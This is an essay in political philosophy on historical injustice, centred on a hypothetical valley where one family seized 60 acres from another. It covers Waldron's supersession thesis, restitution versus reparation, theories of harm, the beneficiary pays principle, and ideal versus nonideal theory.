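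In his 2004 article Waldron asked whether the thesis could one day apply to Israeli settlements in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. He considered their founding undeniably unjust, and he thought the changes that mattered in New Zealand were missing. The settlers all lived within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. Many of them wanted to extend that state's borders, which would give them more places to live, whereas supersession applies to people who have no other choices.

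Waldron treated the existence of Israel differently. Whatever one thinks of 1948, most Israelis have nowhere to return to, and he wrote that driving them out would be catastrophically unjust. But this doesn't show that Palestinian refugees have lost their right to return, because both peoples might be able to live there. An argument against return would have to show that keeping a Jewish majority matters enough, as a question of justice, to override a right the refugees would otherwise have. Waldron noted that most modern states contain several peoples who have to live together, and that Jews had come close to perishing in other people's states. He left the question open. Meyer, in *Historical Injustice and the Right of Return*, thinks that supersession doesn't significantly undermine the refugees' claims.

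Waldron also accepted the disturbing consequence that an expulsion changes the facts to which justice must respond if it leaves the expelled people with no real prospect of returning. His test depends on who is near the resource and can't leave, so it can leave out people who have already been forced away.

### Applying it to the 60 acres

Supersession requires today's distribution to be just by today's standards. A defender of the status quo therefore can't use the thesis to avoid arguing that the status quo is just. That argument would fail in the valley, because B has too little on 10 acres while A has plenty on 100.

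The facts could change. Suppose each person needs 4 acres to live on, so A's own 40 acres support ten people. Suppose also that B is down to two members, nobody in A's family can find a living elsewhere, and A may keep stolen land only if it needs that land to survive.

| Members of family A | Acres A needs | Stolen acres A may keep | Acres A must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 15 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
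| 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

The middle rows are cases of what Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore call partial supersession, as reported in Lambrecht's *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025). As A's family grows, B's claim gradually weakens. The change may also be temporary. If half of A's family finds work in the city, the reason for letting A keep the extra land disappears.

The answer also depends on the theory of justice. With twenty people in A and two in B, an equal division would give everyone 5 acres, so A would have 100 and B 10, as they do now. Someone who believes in equal shares would say that the injustice has been fully superseded, whereas someone who lets only survival override a title would return 20 acres to B. But the egalitarian never gave much weight to B's title to 70 acres. People who rely on old titles to defend everything else they own can't consistently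 appeal to equality to keep the 60 acres.

A may also have been able to feed twenty-five people because of the extra land, while B's children left for the city because 10 acres couldn't support them. Waldron would say, correctly, that A's children are there and need to eat. But B's relatives in the city may need to eat too, and the village should count them if they would come back to farm. If ten of them returned, B's family would have twelve members, and equal rations would give A's twenty-five about 74 acres and B's family about 36.

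### Seize it and wait

The obvious objection to the thesis is that it rewards people who seize land and hold it long enough. Waldron replies that the thesis gives nobody a reason to tolerate an injustice now. Others should stop an unjust seizure, or reverse it at once if it has already happened. The prospect that the holding may one day become just is not even a "scintilla" of a reason to leave it in place. That prospect may instead be a reason to hurry, because victims who foresee it suffer more.

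This is a claim about what the village ought to do, but the objection is about what A will do, and A only has to expect the village to be slow. Waldron answers that people shouldn't pretend supersession is false to deter thieves. He compares such pretence to hanging an innocent man to discourage worse crimes. If justice requires G to share water with F's children, G must share it, whatever lesson future invaders draw.

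The comparison is convincing about thirst, but much less so about A's attachment to the land. Refusing to count attachment that formed on stolen land doesn't punish anyone for a crime they didn't commit. The University of Graz's *About the Project*, which describes a research project on historical injustice, hypothesizes that the best version of the thesis depends partly on how far it encourages people to change circumstances unjustly. A version that counts urgent need but ignores attachment would encourage them less. Making A pay for the years it held the land would also discourage them.

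### Returning the land and repairing the wrong

Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron conflated claims to restitution with claims to reparation. Restitution is the return of the stolen thing, and it can come from whoever now has it. Reparation is what a wrongdoer owes to the people he injured, and it can take the form of money, public programmes or an apology. If someone steals a bicycle and keeps it for a month, he owes the owner the bicycle and her bus fares for that month. If he has wrecked it, he can't return it, but he still owes her reparation.

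Changed circumstances can block restitution, because taking the land back might leave innocent people destitute. Harrison thinks such changes hardly ever block reparation. Even if both parties have barely enough to live on, the one who owes reparation can apologise now and pay when conditions improve. For Maori groups he suggests reserved government posts, special assistance, or help with buying ancestral land when it comes up for sale. The Crown's 1998 settlement with Ngai Tahu was partly of this kind. It included an apology, NZ$170 million and a right of first refusal on certain Crown land.

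The charge of confusion fits Waldron's 1992 article better than his later work. In 2004 he already treated compensation for the original invasion as a separate question from whether F may stay. In *Supersession*, a 2022 reply to seven critics, he goes further and accepts that supersession ends claims to restitution but not claims to compensation for the wrong itself or for the years it continued.

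Meyer and Waligore object that this allows far more compensation than Waldron realises, and that it fits badly with his view that justice should mainly look at present people and their needs. In the valley, suppose the 60 acres would have rented for $2,000 a year over the fifty years since the seizure. The unpaid rent comes to $100,000, or about $226,000 with interest at 3 per cent, which is more than four times what A would accept for the land. If A had to pay this at once, it would have to sell the land that its need had entitled it to keep. So need must also be able to limit or postpone compensation, though it rarely eliminates the debt.

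Harrison's view has its own difficulty, because he says that only the transgressor can satisfy a claim to reparation. The New Zealand Crown still exists, but A's grandparents are dead, so there is a further question about what their innocent heirs owe.

### Can a past wrong injure people born after it?

Harrison also requires the claimant to have been injured by the wrong. Lambrecht thinks this requirement exposes Harrison's account to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose B's daughter had to look for work after the seizure and met her husband at a dairy. Without the seizure, their children would never have been born. So the seizure can't have made those children worse off than they would otherwise have been, and on Harrison's account they seem to have no claim.

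Causes are a problem too. After fifty years, B might have been poor anyway because of bad harvests or bad decisions.

Lambrecht's solution is to base the claim on being wronged instead of being injured. A man who sneaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while she is away wrongs her, even if she never finds out and the bed is undamaged. Lambrecht then needs to explain how a past act can wrong people who weren't yet alive. The philosopher Rahul Kumar offers one answer. He argues that American slavery marked Black people, as a type, as inferior, and so also wronged later members of that type.

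That is plausible for slavery but harder to apply to the valley, where A wanted good land and had no theory about B's family. B can reply more simply that its grandchildren were already alive last year, when A kept the land and paid no rent. A's refusal to pay left them poorer and played no part in bringing them into existence.

### Is the injustice past?

Many critics doubt that supersession applies, because they think the injustice never stopped. The philosopher Murdock argues that settler colonialism is continuous, and that Waldron's way of thinking about time fixes Indigenous nations in an unrecoverable past. Sparrow (2000), in *History and Collective Responsibility*, argues that non-Aboriginal Australians today still take part in the injustices that earlier Australians committed. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a collection of articles, reports that Macarena Marey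 and Alejandro de Oto likewise treat historical injustices as contemporary ones.

An injustice can be called "continuing" because nobody has ever returned the land. Waldron accepts this but asks whether keeping the land is still unjust, so pointing out that it was never returned doesn't answer him. An injustice can also be continuing because people are still committing the same kind of wrong. Sanderson, as Lambrecht reports him, argues that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions, and that the subordination of those institutions continues. If so, the arrangement is unjust by today's standards, and changed circumstances don't excuse it.

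Waldron replies that evidence like this bears on whether supersession has happened in a particular country, not on whether it can happen. He is right about the logic, but his opponents can accept this reply and still keep most of what they want in practice, since they mainly dispute the claim that supersession has happened in their own case.

Political authority may also be easier to return than land. Harrison cites the philosopher Cara Nine, who separates ownership of land from the right to make and enforce laws over it. Restoring a people's authority over a region need not evict any farmers, so the argument from thirst has little force here. Waldron answers that people now expect governments to do much more than they did in 1840, and that a restored authority might not be able to do it. That may justify shared powers or a gradual handover, but it is a poor reason to refuse altogether, especially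 where the existing government denied the other authority the chance to learn.

In *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, Christie raises a different worry, about who decides which changes count. Waldron's account of property starts from a thing's role in an individual's life and plans. A people that sees itself as belonging to a place, with duties to it, may not agree that its tie to the land weakens because others have farmed there for a century. Waldron has conceded that his account of people's links to land was thin and that Indigenous understandings should supplement it.

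This objection is weakest where the change is a matter of survival, since hardly any moral tradition would let children die of thirst to protect a title. It is much stronger where the supposed change is that the victims have got used to their loss. In the valley, A may ask the village to consider how many people it has to feed, but B should have a say in whether its own claim has faded.

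## Whether taking back wrongful gains harms the people who hold them

Even if B's claim to the 60 acres has survived, A can object that returning the land would harm people who never stole anything. Nearly everyone accepts that people shouldn't harm others without a very good reason. Whether that rule supports A's objection depends on the baseline against which harm is measured.

### Four holders

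Here are four people who hold something that they or somebody before them gained by a wrong.

- A thief has a stolen bicycle worth $300, and a constable makes him give it back.
- A student paid a thief $200 for a similar bicycle and had no reason to suspect anything. The constable takes it from her and returns it to its owner.
- A granddaughter of the people who seized B's land farms the 60 acres, and the village gives them back to B.
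- An electrician earns $30 an hour. He would earn $25 if his union hadn't turned away Black applicants for decades, which left the town short of electricians. The union dropped the ban before he joined. The town now trains people from the families it kept out, and his wage falls to $25.

Each holder ends up with less of something useful, so each return sets back an interest. Hardly anyone thinks that the constable wrongs the thief. People are less sure whether the others, who did nothing wrong, are wronged. Accounts of harm treat these cases differently.

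| | Counterfactual account | Feinberg's account | Entitlement baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Harm, with good reason | Setback but no harm | No loss |
| Student | Harm, perhaps with good reason | No harm if the owner has the better claim | No bicycle to lose, but she is out $200 |
| Granddaughter | Harm, perhaps with good reason | No harm if B's claim still stands | No land to lose, but perhaps years of work |
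| Electrician | Harm, perhaps with good reason | No harm, unless he has a right to the old wage | No loss if $25 is the fair wage |

### Counting every loss as harm

On a counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. All four returns harm the holders in this sense. It doesn't follow that the returns are wrong, because some harms are justified, such as the fine a judge gives a drunk driver.

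On this account, an observer can work out how much the granddaughter loses without deciding who ought to own the land. But the account also implies that having to return stolen property harms the thief, as the theft harmed his victim, and anyone who wants to give the thief's harm less weight needs a further reason. Without one, a poor thief who needs a bicycle to get to work might be allowed to keep one he stole from a rich owner who hardly rides.

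The size of the harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If B is about to win the land back in court and the village returns it a month early, A loses a month's grazing. If A controls the courts and would have kept the land permanently, A loses all 60 acres. So the longer an injustice would otherwise have lasted, the more ending it harms the people who benefit from it.

Another test compares people with their own earlier condition, which *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) calls historical worsening. This removes the odd dependence on the courts, but the result is no better for B. The granddaughter has farmed the 60 acres and would lose them. B's grandchildren were born with 10 acres and have never had more, so by this test they have lost no land.

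### Harm as a wrongful setback

Philosophers often discuss harm because of the harm principle, roughly the idea that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, points out that if any bad effect counts as harm, the principle protects too little liberty. For example, a man who opens a better bakery than his neighbour's has a bad effect on him.

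In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) therefore used a narrower sense of "harm". A setback to someone's interests counts as a harm under the principle only if it wrongs her, usually by violating her rights. In this sense, the new baker doesn't harm the old one, and the constable doesn't harm the thief. The town doesn't harm the electrician either, since he has no right to a shortage of competitors.

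In an earlier essay, Feinberg observed that bad luck can block an interest but only human beings can invade one. He thought that only an invasion harms people in the usual legal sense, though an earthquake or a plague does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. Someone who follows him can therefore admit that the granddaughter's loss is real and bad for her while denying that the village harms her. This is an advantage over refusing to count the loss.

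A drawback of Feinberg's account is that people have to settle who is in the right before they can call anything a harm. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz as saying that harm is a normative concept, which gets its specific meaning from the moral theory around it. The student's case shows the difficulty. English law generally returns stolen goods to the owner, even from a buyer who acted in good faith, while Italian law generally lets such a buyer keep them. On Feinberg's account, taking the bicycle from the student harms her if the Italian rule is just but not if the English one is, so knowing what she lost isn't enough to decide whether she was harmed.

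Holtug doubts that any of the usual accounts of harm, moralised or not, gives a plausible harm principle. If he is right, the principle can't settle whether to return the land. Even on Feinberg's account, A can't show that the return is unjust by calling it harmful, because A would first have to show that it is unjust.

### Nothing to lose

An entitlement baseline goes further than Feinberg does, implying that the thief loses nothing that counts when the bicycle is taken back, because he never had a claim to it. In the same way, A's net change was zero when the valley's accounts started from 40 acres. The owner would tell the thief the same thing, and this baseline stops wrongdoers from presenting the correction of a wrong as a second wrong.

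But the description now includes a verdict on justice. Suppose A asks why it is fair to take the land, and B answers that A loses nothing by it. A asks why it loses nothing, and B answers that the land was never rightfully A's. The justification rests entirely on the second answer. B would have done better to start there, because talking about losses only makes a claim about justice sound like accounting.

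The baseline also gives the same result whether the land is returned carefully or brutally. The village might give the granddaughter a year's notice or put her out on a winter night, and either way, measured against the baseline, she has neither gained nor lost land. A defender can add that she is entitled to decent treatment, but then the baseline has to include entitlements other than land.

It also matters who takes the thing. In 2001 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a man whose car the Derbyshire police had seized. The trial judge found that the car was stolen and that the man knew it, but nobody had identified the owner. The court held that the man could have the car back, because possession gave him a better claim than the police had. So a person with no right to a thing against its owner can still have a right to it against everyone else. A stranger who seized the 60 acres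 from A would wrong A as well as B.

### The slave owner's proposal

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) contains the best-known case in which the expected baseline differs from the moral one. Kiener quotes it in *Coercion*. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some service now.

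Suppose an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes not to beat him this time if he does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave escapes a beating if he agrees and is no worse off than usual if he refuses. It is a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't beat him or own him at all, and proposes to beat him unless he obeys.

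Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers is the one that matters. The slave prefers not to be a slave, so the owner is threatening him. This gives the right answer here, but it would be a poor rule for restitution. Suppose nobody has challenged A for fifty years, and the village now says that A may keep 10 of the stolen acres if it hands over the other 50 by June, but will otherwise lose all 60. This is a threat compared with what A expected, which was to keep all 60 acres, but a generous offer compared with what A owes. A prefers what it expected, as the beneficiaries of an injustice nearly always will, so on Nozick's rule the village is threatening A.

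Nozick was writing about coercion, not about returning land, and critics also attacked his reliance on the recipient's preference. Others tried to explain coercion without moral baselines. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better position. For example, an employer might offer a low wage while stopping the worker from looking elsewhere. The slave owner also fits that description, and a reader can see this without first deciding that slavery is wrong.

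According to Kiener, opponents of moralised definitions of coercion say that these definitions are circular and get the explanation backwards. People want to say that the slave owner acts wrongly because he coerces, which they can't do if "coerces" already means "acts wrongly". Kiener adds that these opponents often admit they need some value judgment to explain when pressure invalidates consent, so neutral definitions only postpone that judgment.

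According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, whose theory of coercion was moralised, thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. The same approach is probably best for harm. If the village wants to know how much help the granddaughter will need, it should compare her life after the return with her life now. If it wants to know whether she can veto the return, it should ask what she is entitled to. It would be a mistake to use the answer to one question to settle the other, for instance by concluding that the village owes her $50,000 because the return would cost her that much.

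### What innocent holders owe

So far the electrician and the granddaughter have only had to put up with a loss. Some philosophers think people like them have a duty to give something up. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt (2007) argues that people can acquire duties to the victims of an injustice by benefiting from it, even if they neither wanted nor caused it, just as they can acquire duties by making a promise or doing wrong. Roughly, he thinks that someone who sincerely objects to an injustice can't be content to keep what she gained from it while its victims go without. This view is now known as the beneficiary pays principle.

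Goodin (2013), in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, discusses making innocent beneficiaries give up what they gained, which can be asked of them without accusing them of anything. As Duus-Otterström (2017) describes this approach in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, the tainted benefits go back into society's general pool. Under Butt's principle, they go to the victims. Putting the valley's land into the pool is a bad idea, because everybody knows whose land it was. The pool makes more sense for the electrician's extra $5 an hour, since nobody knows which of the people the union turned away would have qualified.

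Not everyone who benefits from a wrong owes something to its victims. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, imagine that a terrorist sets off a bomb and Bill takes refuge in a café, where he meets Susan. They go into business together and make a fortune. It seems far-fetched that they owe the injured anything because they benefited. But if Bill steals John's car, gives it to an unsuspecting Susan and disappears, she plainly has to return it.

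Barry and Wiens explain the difference by saying that innocent beneficiaries owe something to the victims if and only if keeping the benefit sustains a wrongful harm. This can happen in two ways. A person may hold a thing, or its value, to which the victim has a claim, as Susan does with the car. Or she may profit from an advantage that she gained through a practice that violates other people's claims. In their example of the second way, senior members of a law firm disadvantage women who seek promotion. No particular woman has a claim to any one post, so the promoted men can't simply hand one back. But these men have profited from a process that violated the women's claims, and Barry and Wiens suggest that they might have to submit to a fresh evaluation.

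The granddaughter is in Susan's position, and the electrician is in the position of the promoted men. The electrician might say that he is good at his job and would have got in anyway. Barry and Wiens answer a similar excuse with the example of a firm that gets a government contract because somebody else paid a bribe. They argue that even if the firm would have won honestly, it must at least accept a new round of bidding. They don't extend the duty to men who had the advantage but gained nothing from it, such as men rejected by a university that also discriminated against women. By the same reasoning, a white applicant who failed the union's entrance exam owes no more than other citizens do.

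Their account also avoids the non-identity problem, which would excuse the granddaughter if she owed her existence to the seizure, since it then couldn't have made her better off. On their account, all that matters is whether she now holds something to which B has an unresolved claim. If the village pays B in full, that claim is settled, though A may then owe the village what it paid.

Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarises a serious objection to duties of this kind, made by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. If people undermine their condemnation of an injustice by keeping its benefits, then victims who decline to take back what they lost should undermine theirs too, which is hard to believe. He concludes that defenders of the duty must find a new explanation for it or give it up. But he allows that innocent beneficiaries may have to bear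 more of the costs on other grounds.

Another objection is that anyone who truly regrets an injustice has a reason to repair it, whether or not she gained from it. The luck egalitarian Carl Knight similarly suggests that beneficiaries have good luck to share with people who had bad luck. Barry and Wiens reply that this can't explain why Susan owes the car to John rather than to any unlucky person. Duus-Otterström makes the more modest claim that benefiting from an injustice gives someone an extra reason to help its victims.

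The idea of sustaining a harm is persuasive in Susan's case because John's loss ends when she returns the car. It is weaker in the electrician's case because, if he gives away $5 an hour, the people the union turned away still have no trade and may not receive any of the money. Perhaps he does his share by paying his taxes toward the training scheme and not voting against it. Either way, the objections do little to help A, because B doesn't need a theory of benefit to reclaim a particular piece of land, any more than John needs one to reclaim his car.

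### Losses from relying on a gain

The student who gives up the bicycle has two losses that are easy to confuse. She loses the bicycle, worth $300, and she has spent $200 that she would still have if the thief had never approached her. She should end up without the bicycle, but there is no reason she should also end up $200 poorer. If the constable catches the thief, the thief should repay her.

French law partly protects such buyers. An owner can usually reclaim stolen goods within three years, but if the holder bought them at a market or from a dealer in similar things, the owner has to refund the price. This spares the student the loss, but the victim has to pay to get her own bicycle back. It is better for the thief to pay or, failing that, a public fund.

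Common law has a more general defence, called "change of position", for people who innocently receive something and then rearrange their lives around it. As Barry and Wiens describe it, the defence can reduce or eliminate the owner's claim if repayment would leave the recipient worse off than if she had never received the thing.

They adapt an example from Butt. A householder has saved $2,000 to repave his driveway. His neighbour has already paid a contractor $2,000 to pave hers. Her enemy swaps the house numbers, so the contractor paves the householder's driveway, and the householder finds a note describing it as a gift from a friend. He is delighted and spends his savings on a holiday. By the time the neighbour finds out, the enemy has vanished.

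Making him pay $2,000 that he no longer has seems harsh, but so does leaving her with the whole loss. They could each bear $1,000. Barry and Wiens also mention asking what he would have paid for the holiday if he had already paid for the driveway. Suppose the answer is $700. If he pays her that much, he keeps the driveway and the holiday and is exactly as well off as if nobody had swapped the numbers. If he pays $1,000, he is $300 worse off because of somebody else's trick. But if he pays only $700, she is still short $1,300. Goodin and Barry (2014), in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, consider using public money where the beneficiary's share isn't enough.

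Suppose the granddaughter turned down an apprenticeship at eighteen to farm the 60 acres. At forty-five she has to start again, which costs her $80,000 compared with the career she gave up. Her family had the land for those 27 years without paying the $2,000 a year it would have rented for, a benefit of $54,000. If all of that benefit went to her, her net loss from relying on the land is $26,000. If starting again cost her only $40,000, she would have no net loss, even though she would still be giving up the farm.

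Barry and Wiens say that even someone who merely suspects that a gift has a shady origin can't later use this defence by appealing to the plans she built on it. That matters in the valley because the granddaughter, though innocent of the seizure, has always known about it, as everyone there does. Her best argument is that she may have a legitimate expectation against the village, though not against B. A choice she made at eighteen, on her parents' advice, also deserves more sympathy than a barn she built at forty.

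The same distinction shows why it was odd to pay slaveholders for the people they had to free, since the payment replaced the gain itself. Payments for losses from relying on slavery would have been smaller and would have gone to different people, such as a plantation clerk who lost his job.

### What the rule against harming can do for A

A could still say that the village would be doing harm if it moved the fences, but only allowing B's loss to continue if it left them alone. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But as Robert Hale's argument about property brings out, somebody has to keep B off the land, and at present the sheriff does this by removing B's sheep. If he stopped coming, B could walk back in, and it would be strange to say that the sheriff had harmed A by staying at home. On Barry and Wiens's account, A also prolongs the harm of the seizure by keeping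 the land, and so is more than a bystander.

They think such a duty can be demanding. A lawyer who is offered a promotion and learns that the process was rigged against women should refuse it, even if he gets a reputation as a troublemaker. He can't excuse himself by saying that another man would take the job. They allow that it may be too much to ask people to give up a very large benefit to avoid sustaining a very minor harm. That exception might protect a family that would lose its only home over a disputed strip of garden, but not a family with 100 acres whose neighbour has 10 and ought to have 70.

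The rule helps A much more on how to return the land. The village shouldn't take 70 acres when it is owed 60, burn the barn, or leave the granddaughter with nowhere to live. If a gentler way of returning the land would leave B almost no worse off, the village should choose it. For example, it could let A harvest the wheat already in the ground and have A pay B rent until then.

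## What a theory for an unjust world should start from: ideal and nonideal theory

If the village lets A harvest its wheat before moving the fences, it accepts an injustice for a few more months in order to end it decently. Decisions like this belong to what John Rawls called nonideal theory, the study of what to do when institutions are unjust or people don't comply with justice. In *A Theory of Justice* he put ideal theory first. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone obeys its rules and that it isn't too poor to sustain them. A nonideal theorist then asks how an actual society could get there.

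Rawls assumed that people would obey the principles he was comparing, so that he could compare them fairly. If a land law works badly in a valley full of thieves, it is hard to tell whether the law or the thieves are to blame. He admitted that injustice is the more urgent problem, but thought that ideal theory offers "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of it.

### Simmons's conditions

Rawls only sketched the nonideal part of his theory, and A. John Simmons developed it in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) sets out the conditions Simmons draws from Rawls. A reform must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, and reformers should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones. Simmons adds that reformers should judge whether a reform is possible and effective by its place in a strategy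 for ending injustice completely. A policy that does the most good this year may therefore be the wrong one if it blocks later progress.

Suppose the village council is considering two proposals. Under the first, A hands over 20 acres and B gives up its claim to the other 40. Under the second, A hands over 5 acres and the council sets up a court where B can sue for the rest. A year from now, B would have 30 acres under the first proposal and 15 under the second. Simmons would prefer the court if it is likely to return the remaining 55 acres to B. He compares reformers to climbers in a mountain range, who may end up on a foothill if they always take the nearest path upwards.

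For Simmons, reform starts from the status quo but is judged against the ideal of justice. A loss counts against a reform only if it damages an interest that justice protects, so today's holdings aren't the baseline for judging reforms. The status quo isn't a default either, because a reformer who finds a permissible, workable step towards justice needs no further reason to take it.

The condition of political possibility gives existing power a bigger role than this suggests. If A's friends hold most of the seats on the council, the council can't return the land without A's agreement. The status quo is then the disagreement point in practice, though nobody has argued that it should be. Simmons, following Rawls, distinguishes obstacles that nobody chose, such as severe poverty, from people's deliberate refusal to do what they know is right. The council has to plan around both, but A can't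 cite its own refusal as a justification, any more than Cohen's kidnapper could.

Hendrix points out that reformers also need a theory of power to predict where they will meet resistance. A may keep the land because it has never questioned its inherited belief that it owns the land, as Mill would suggest, or because its income depends on the land, as Marx would. A follower of Michel Foucault might suspect that the valley's schools and courts have shaped what everybody there, including the reformers, thinks is normal. This possibility makes Hendrix wary of detailed pictures of an ideal society. He thinks people may need some implicit ideal to recognise an improvement, but may do best to begin with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

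Steinhoff (2015), in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*, goes further and argues that Rawls's ideal theory is useless for the real world, though other kinds of ideal theory may be useful. He can cite Rawls, who wondered how the ideal applies, "if indeed it applies at all", to cases of injustice. In an ideal valley, for example, everyone obeys the law and nobody steals land, so the valley needs no court to return it. Rawls's principles also apply to a society's main institutions, so they wouldn't single out 40 acres for A and 70 for B. The council can get those numbers only from the history of the seizure.

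### Sen's comparisons

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a description of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between the options people actually have. Similarly, someone can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world. Sen wrote that the Parisians who stormed the Bastille wanted to remove a clear injustice that they thought they could overcome, not to achieve a perfectly just world.

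Sen doubted that people would agree on a perfect arrangement. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious claim, and Sen thought impartial people could disagree about who should get it. But they may agree on many other comparisons, and he accepted a ranking that leaves some pairs of options undecided.

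The status quo persists when people can't decide, but this gives it no special claim to fill gaps in an incomplete ranking, because it is just one of the options. Suppose the council can't rank a return of all 60 acres against a return of 50 acres with a new drainage system, but ranks both above today's division. It should choose one of the two returns, by tossing a coin if necessary, rather than keep today's division.

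Simmons can object that Sen's approach is short-sighted. A council that compared only next year's holdings would give B the 20 acres and lose the chance of returning the rest. But Sen thought people should judge an outcome together with the process that leads to it, so the council can count B's lost claim against the first proposal. It can also plan twenty years ahead without a theory of a perfectly just valley, since 70 acres for B is a clear goal.

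Sen is right that people can compare two options without an ideal. They do need some standard, which is what Munger and Vanberg asked for. But a standard that could identify the best society could also rank two bad ones directly. Simmons is right that reformers should think about where each step leads.

### What idealisation leaves out

The philosopher Charles Mills made a more political objection in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005). He objected to theorists who start from an idealised picture of society and put off or ignore how society actually works. He accepted moral ideals, which he said nonideal theorists also use. According to Karen Ng's *Social freedom as ideology* (2025), Mills thought such theorising was ineffectual and, worse, served the interests of privileged groups.

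Mills relied on a distinction between abstracting and idealising. Abstracting leaves things out, as every theory does and as a map leaves out most trees. Idealising adds something false, like a bridge on the map where there is only a ford. Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Mills thought this a strange way to describe a country like the United States, whose founders relied on slavery and on land taken from Native Americans. Stanley explains in *The legacy of Charles Mills* that philosophers who consider only ideal justice end up treating these structural injustices as incidental.

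The danger is that someone pictures the valley as a group of free farmers living under an equal land law. B then appears to be just a family with a small farm. The council might offer B a grant, as it would any poor family, and would have no reason to ask how A came to have 100 acres. An observer who ignores the history of today's holdings will treat them as the zero point, even though nobody has argued that they should be.

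Defenders of ideal theory reply that a model can leave something out without denying that it exists. A physicist who ignores friction doesn't believe the world is frictionless, and Rawls knew about slavery and considered it one of the clearest injustices. This is a fair answer to the claim that idealising always hides injustice, but a weaker answer to worries about how people use the models. Some critics of affirmative action, for example, reason that nobody would notice race in a just society, so colleges should stop noticing it now.

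Mills gives the status quo no moral weight, but he pays it more attention than Rawls does. He thinks a theorist has to begin by learning how existing injustices work, or she won't know what needs correcting. So the status quo is the starting point for inquiry as well as for action. Weinberg's *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* describes a spectrum with utopianism at one end and the opposite mistake, excessive realism, at the other. A very strict realist would recommend only a society that is certainly possible, and the only society that meets this standard is our own.

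### The theory of second best

Even if an ideal society would be colour-blind, it doesn't follow that colleges should be colour-blind now. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster identified the same problem in economics in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An ideal economy has to meet several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of them, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy.

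Suppose A also owns the valley's only flour mill. Each sack costs $20 to produce, and the waste from producing it does $60 of damage to B's fields downstream. At a price of $60 the other villagers buy 40 sacks a week, and they buy one sack fewer for each extra dollar. A has no rivals and pays nothing for the damage. In an ideal valley, rival mills would keep prices down and every miller would pay for the damage.

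| | Price | Sacks | Buyers' gain | Millers' profit | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Rival mills only | $20 | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $4,800 | −$1,600 |
| Payment for damage only | $90 | 10 | $50 | $100 | $0 | $150 |
| Both | $80 | 20 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |

Today A charges $60, the price that brings in the most profit. If the council lets rivals open mills on the same stream, the price falls to $20 and people buy twice as much flour, which doubles the loss to B's family, who were already being wronged. The valley is then closer to the ideal in one respect but worse off by $1,600 a week. If the council first makes A pay for the damage, the total rises to $150, and allowing rivals then raises it to $200.

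So the order of reforms matters, and we can't settle it by counting how many features of the ideal a society already has. Sen made a similar point about wine. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than the white is. The union's training scheme for the families it once kept out is another example. An ideal town wouldn't have the scheme because it would have no past discrimination to correct, but abolishing it today would prolong the effects of the ban.

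Suranovic, in *The Theory of the Second-Best*, notes that the theorem has implications for many government policies besides trade. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* goes further and argues that it applies to moral principles as well as to the policies that carry them out. If a society can't satisfy one principle of the ideal theory, the other principles may not be the right ones for it to follow.

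The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that policymakers who know too little to work out the second-best policy should usually follow the first-best rules anyway. If they don't know whether to go above or below the ideal setting, he argued, aiming at it is a sensible bet. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey, who helped originate the theorem, rejects this as a general rule because the effect of any one change depends on the situation in which it happens. Lipsey's objection seems right for the mill, where the council doesn't need to bet because it can see that the waste runs downhill into B's fields.

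### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus turned this kind of problem into a general argument against using an ideal as a guide. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he imagined a map of all possible societies, with similar ones close together and more just ones on higher ground. The ground is rugged because institutions affect one another, so a small change can make a society much more or much less just. People can judge nearby societies fairly well because these resemble what they have lived with, but they are mostly guessing about distant ones.

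Gaus concluded that anyone who takes the ideal as a goal will sometimes have to choose between making a fairly certain gain in justice soon and pursuing a distant ideal, which may make society less just for years. He calls this the tyranny of the ideal because pursuing the ideal may require people to give up improvements they could have had for the sake of something they don't know much about.

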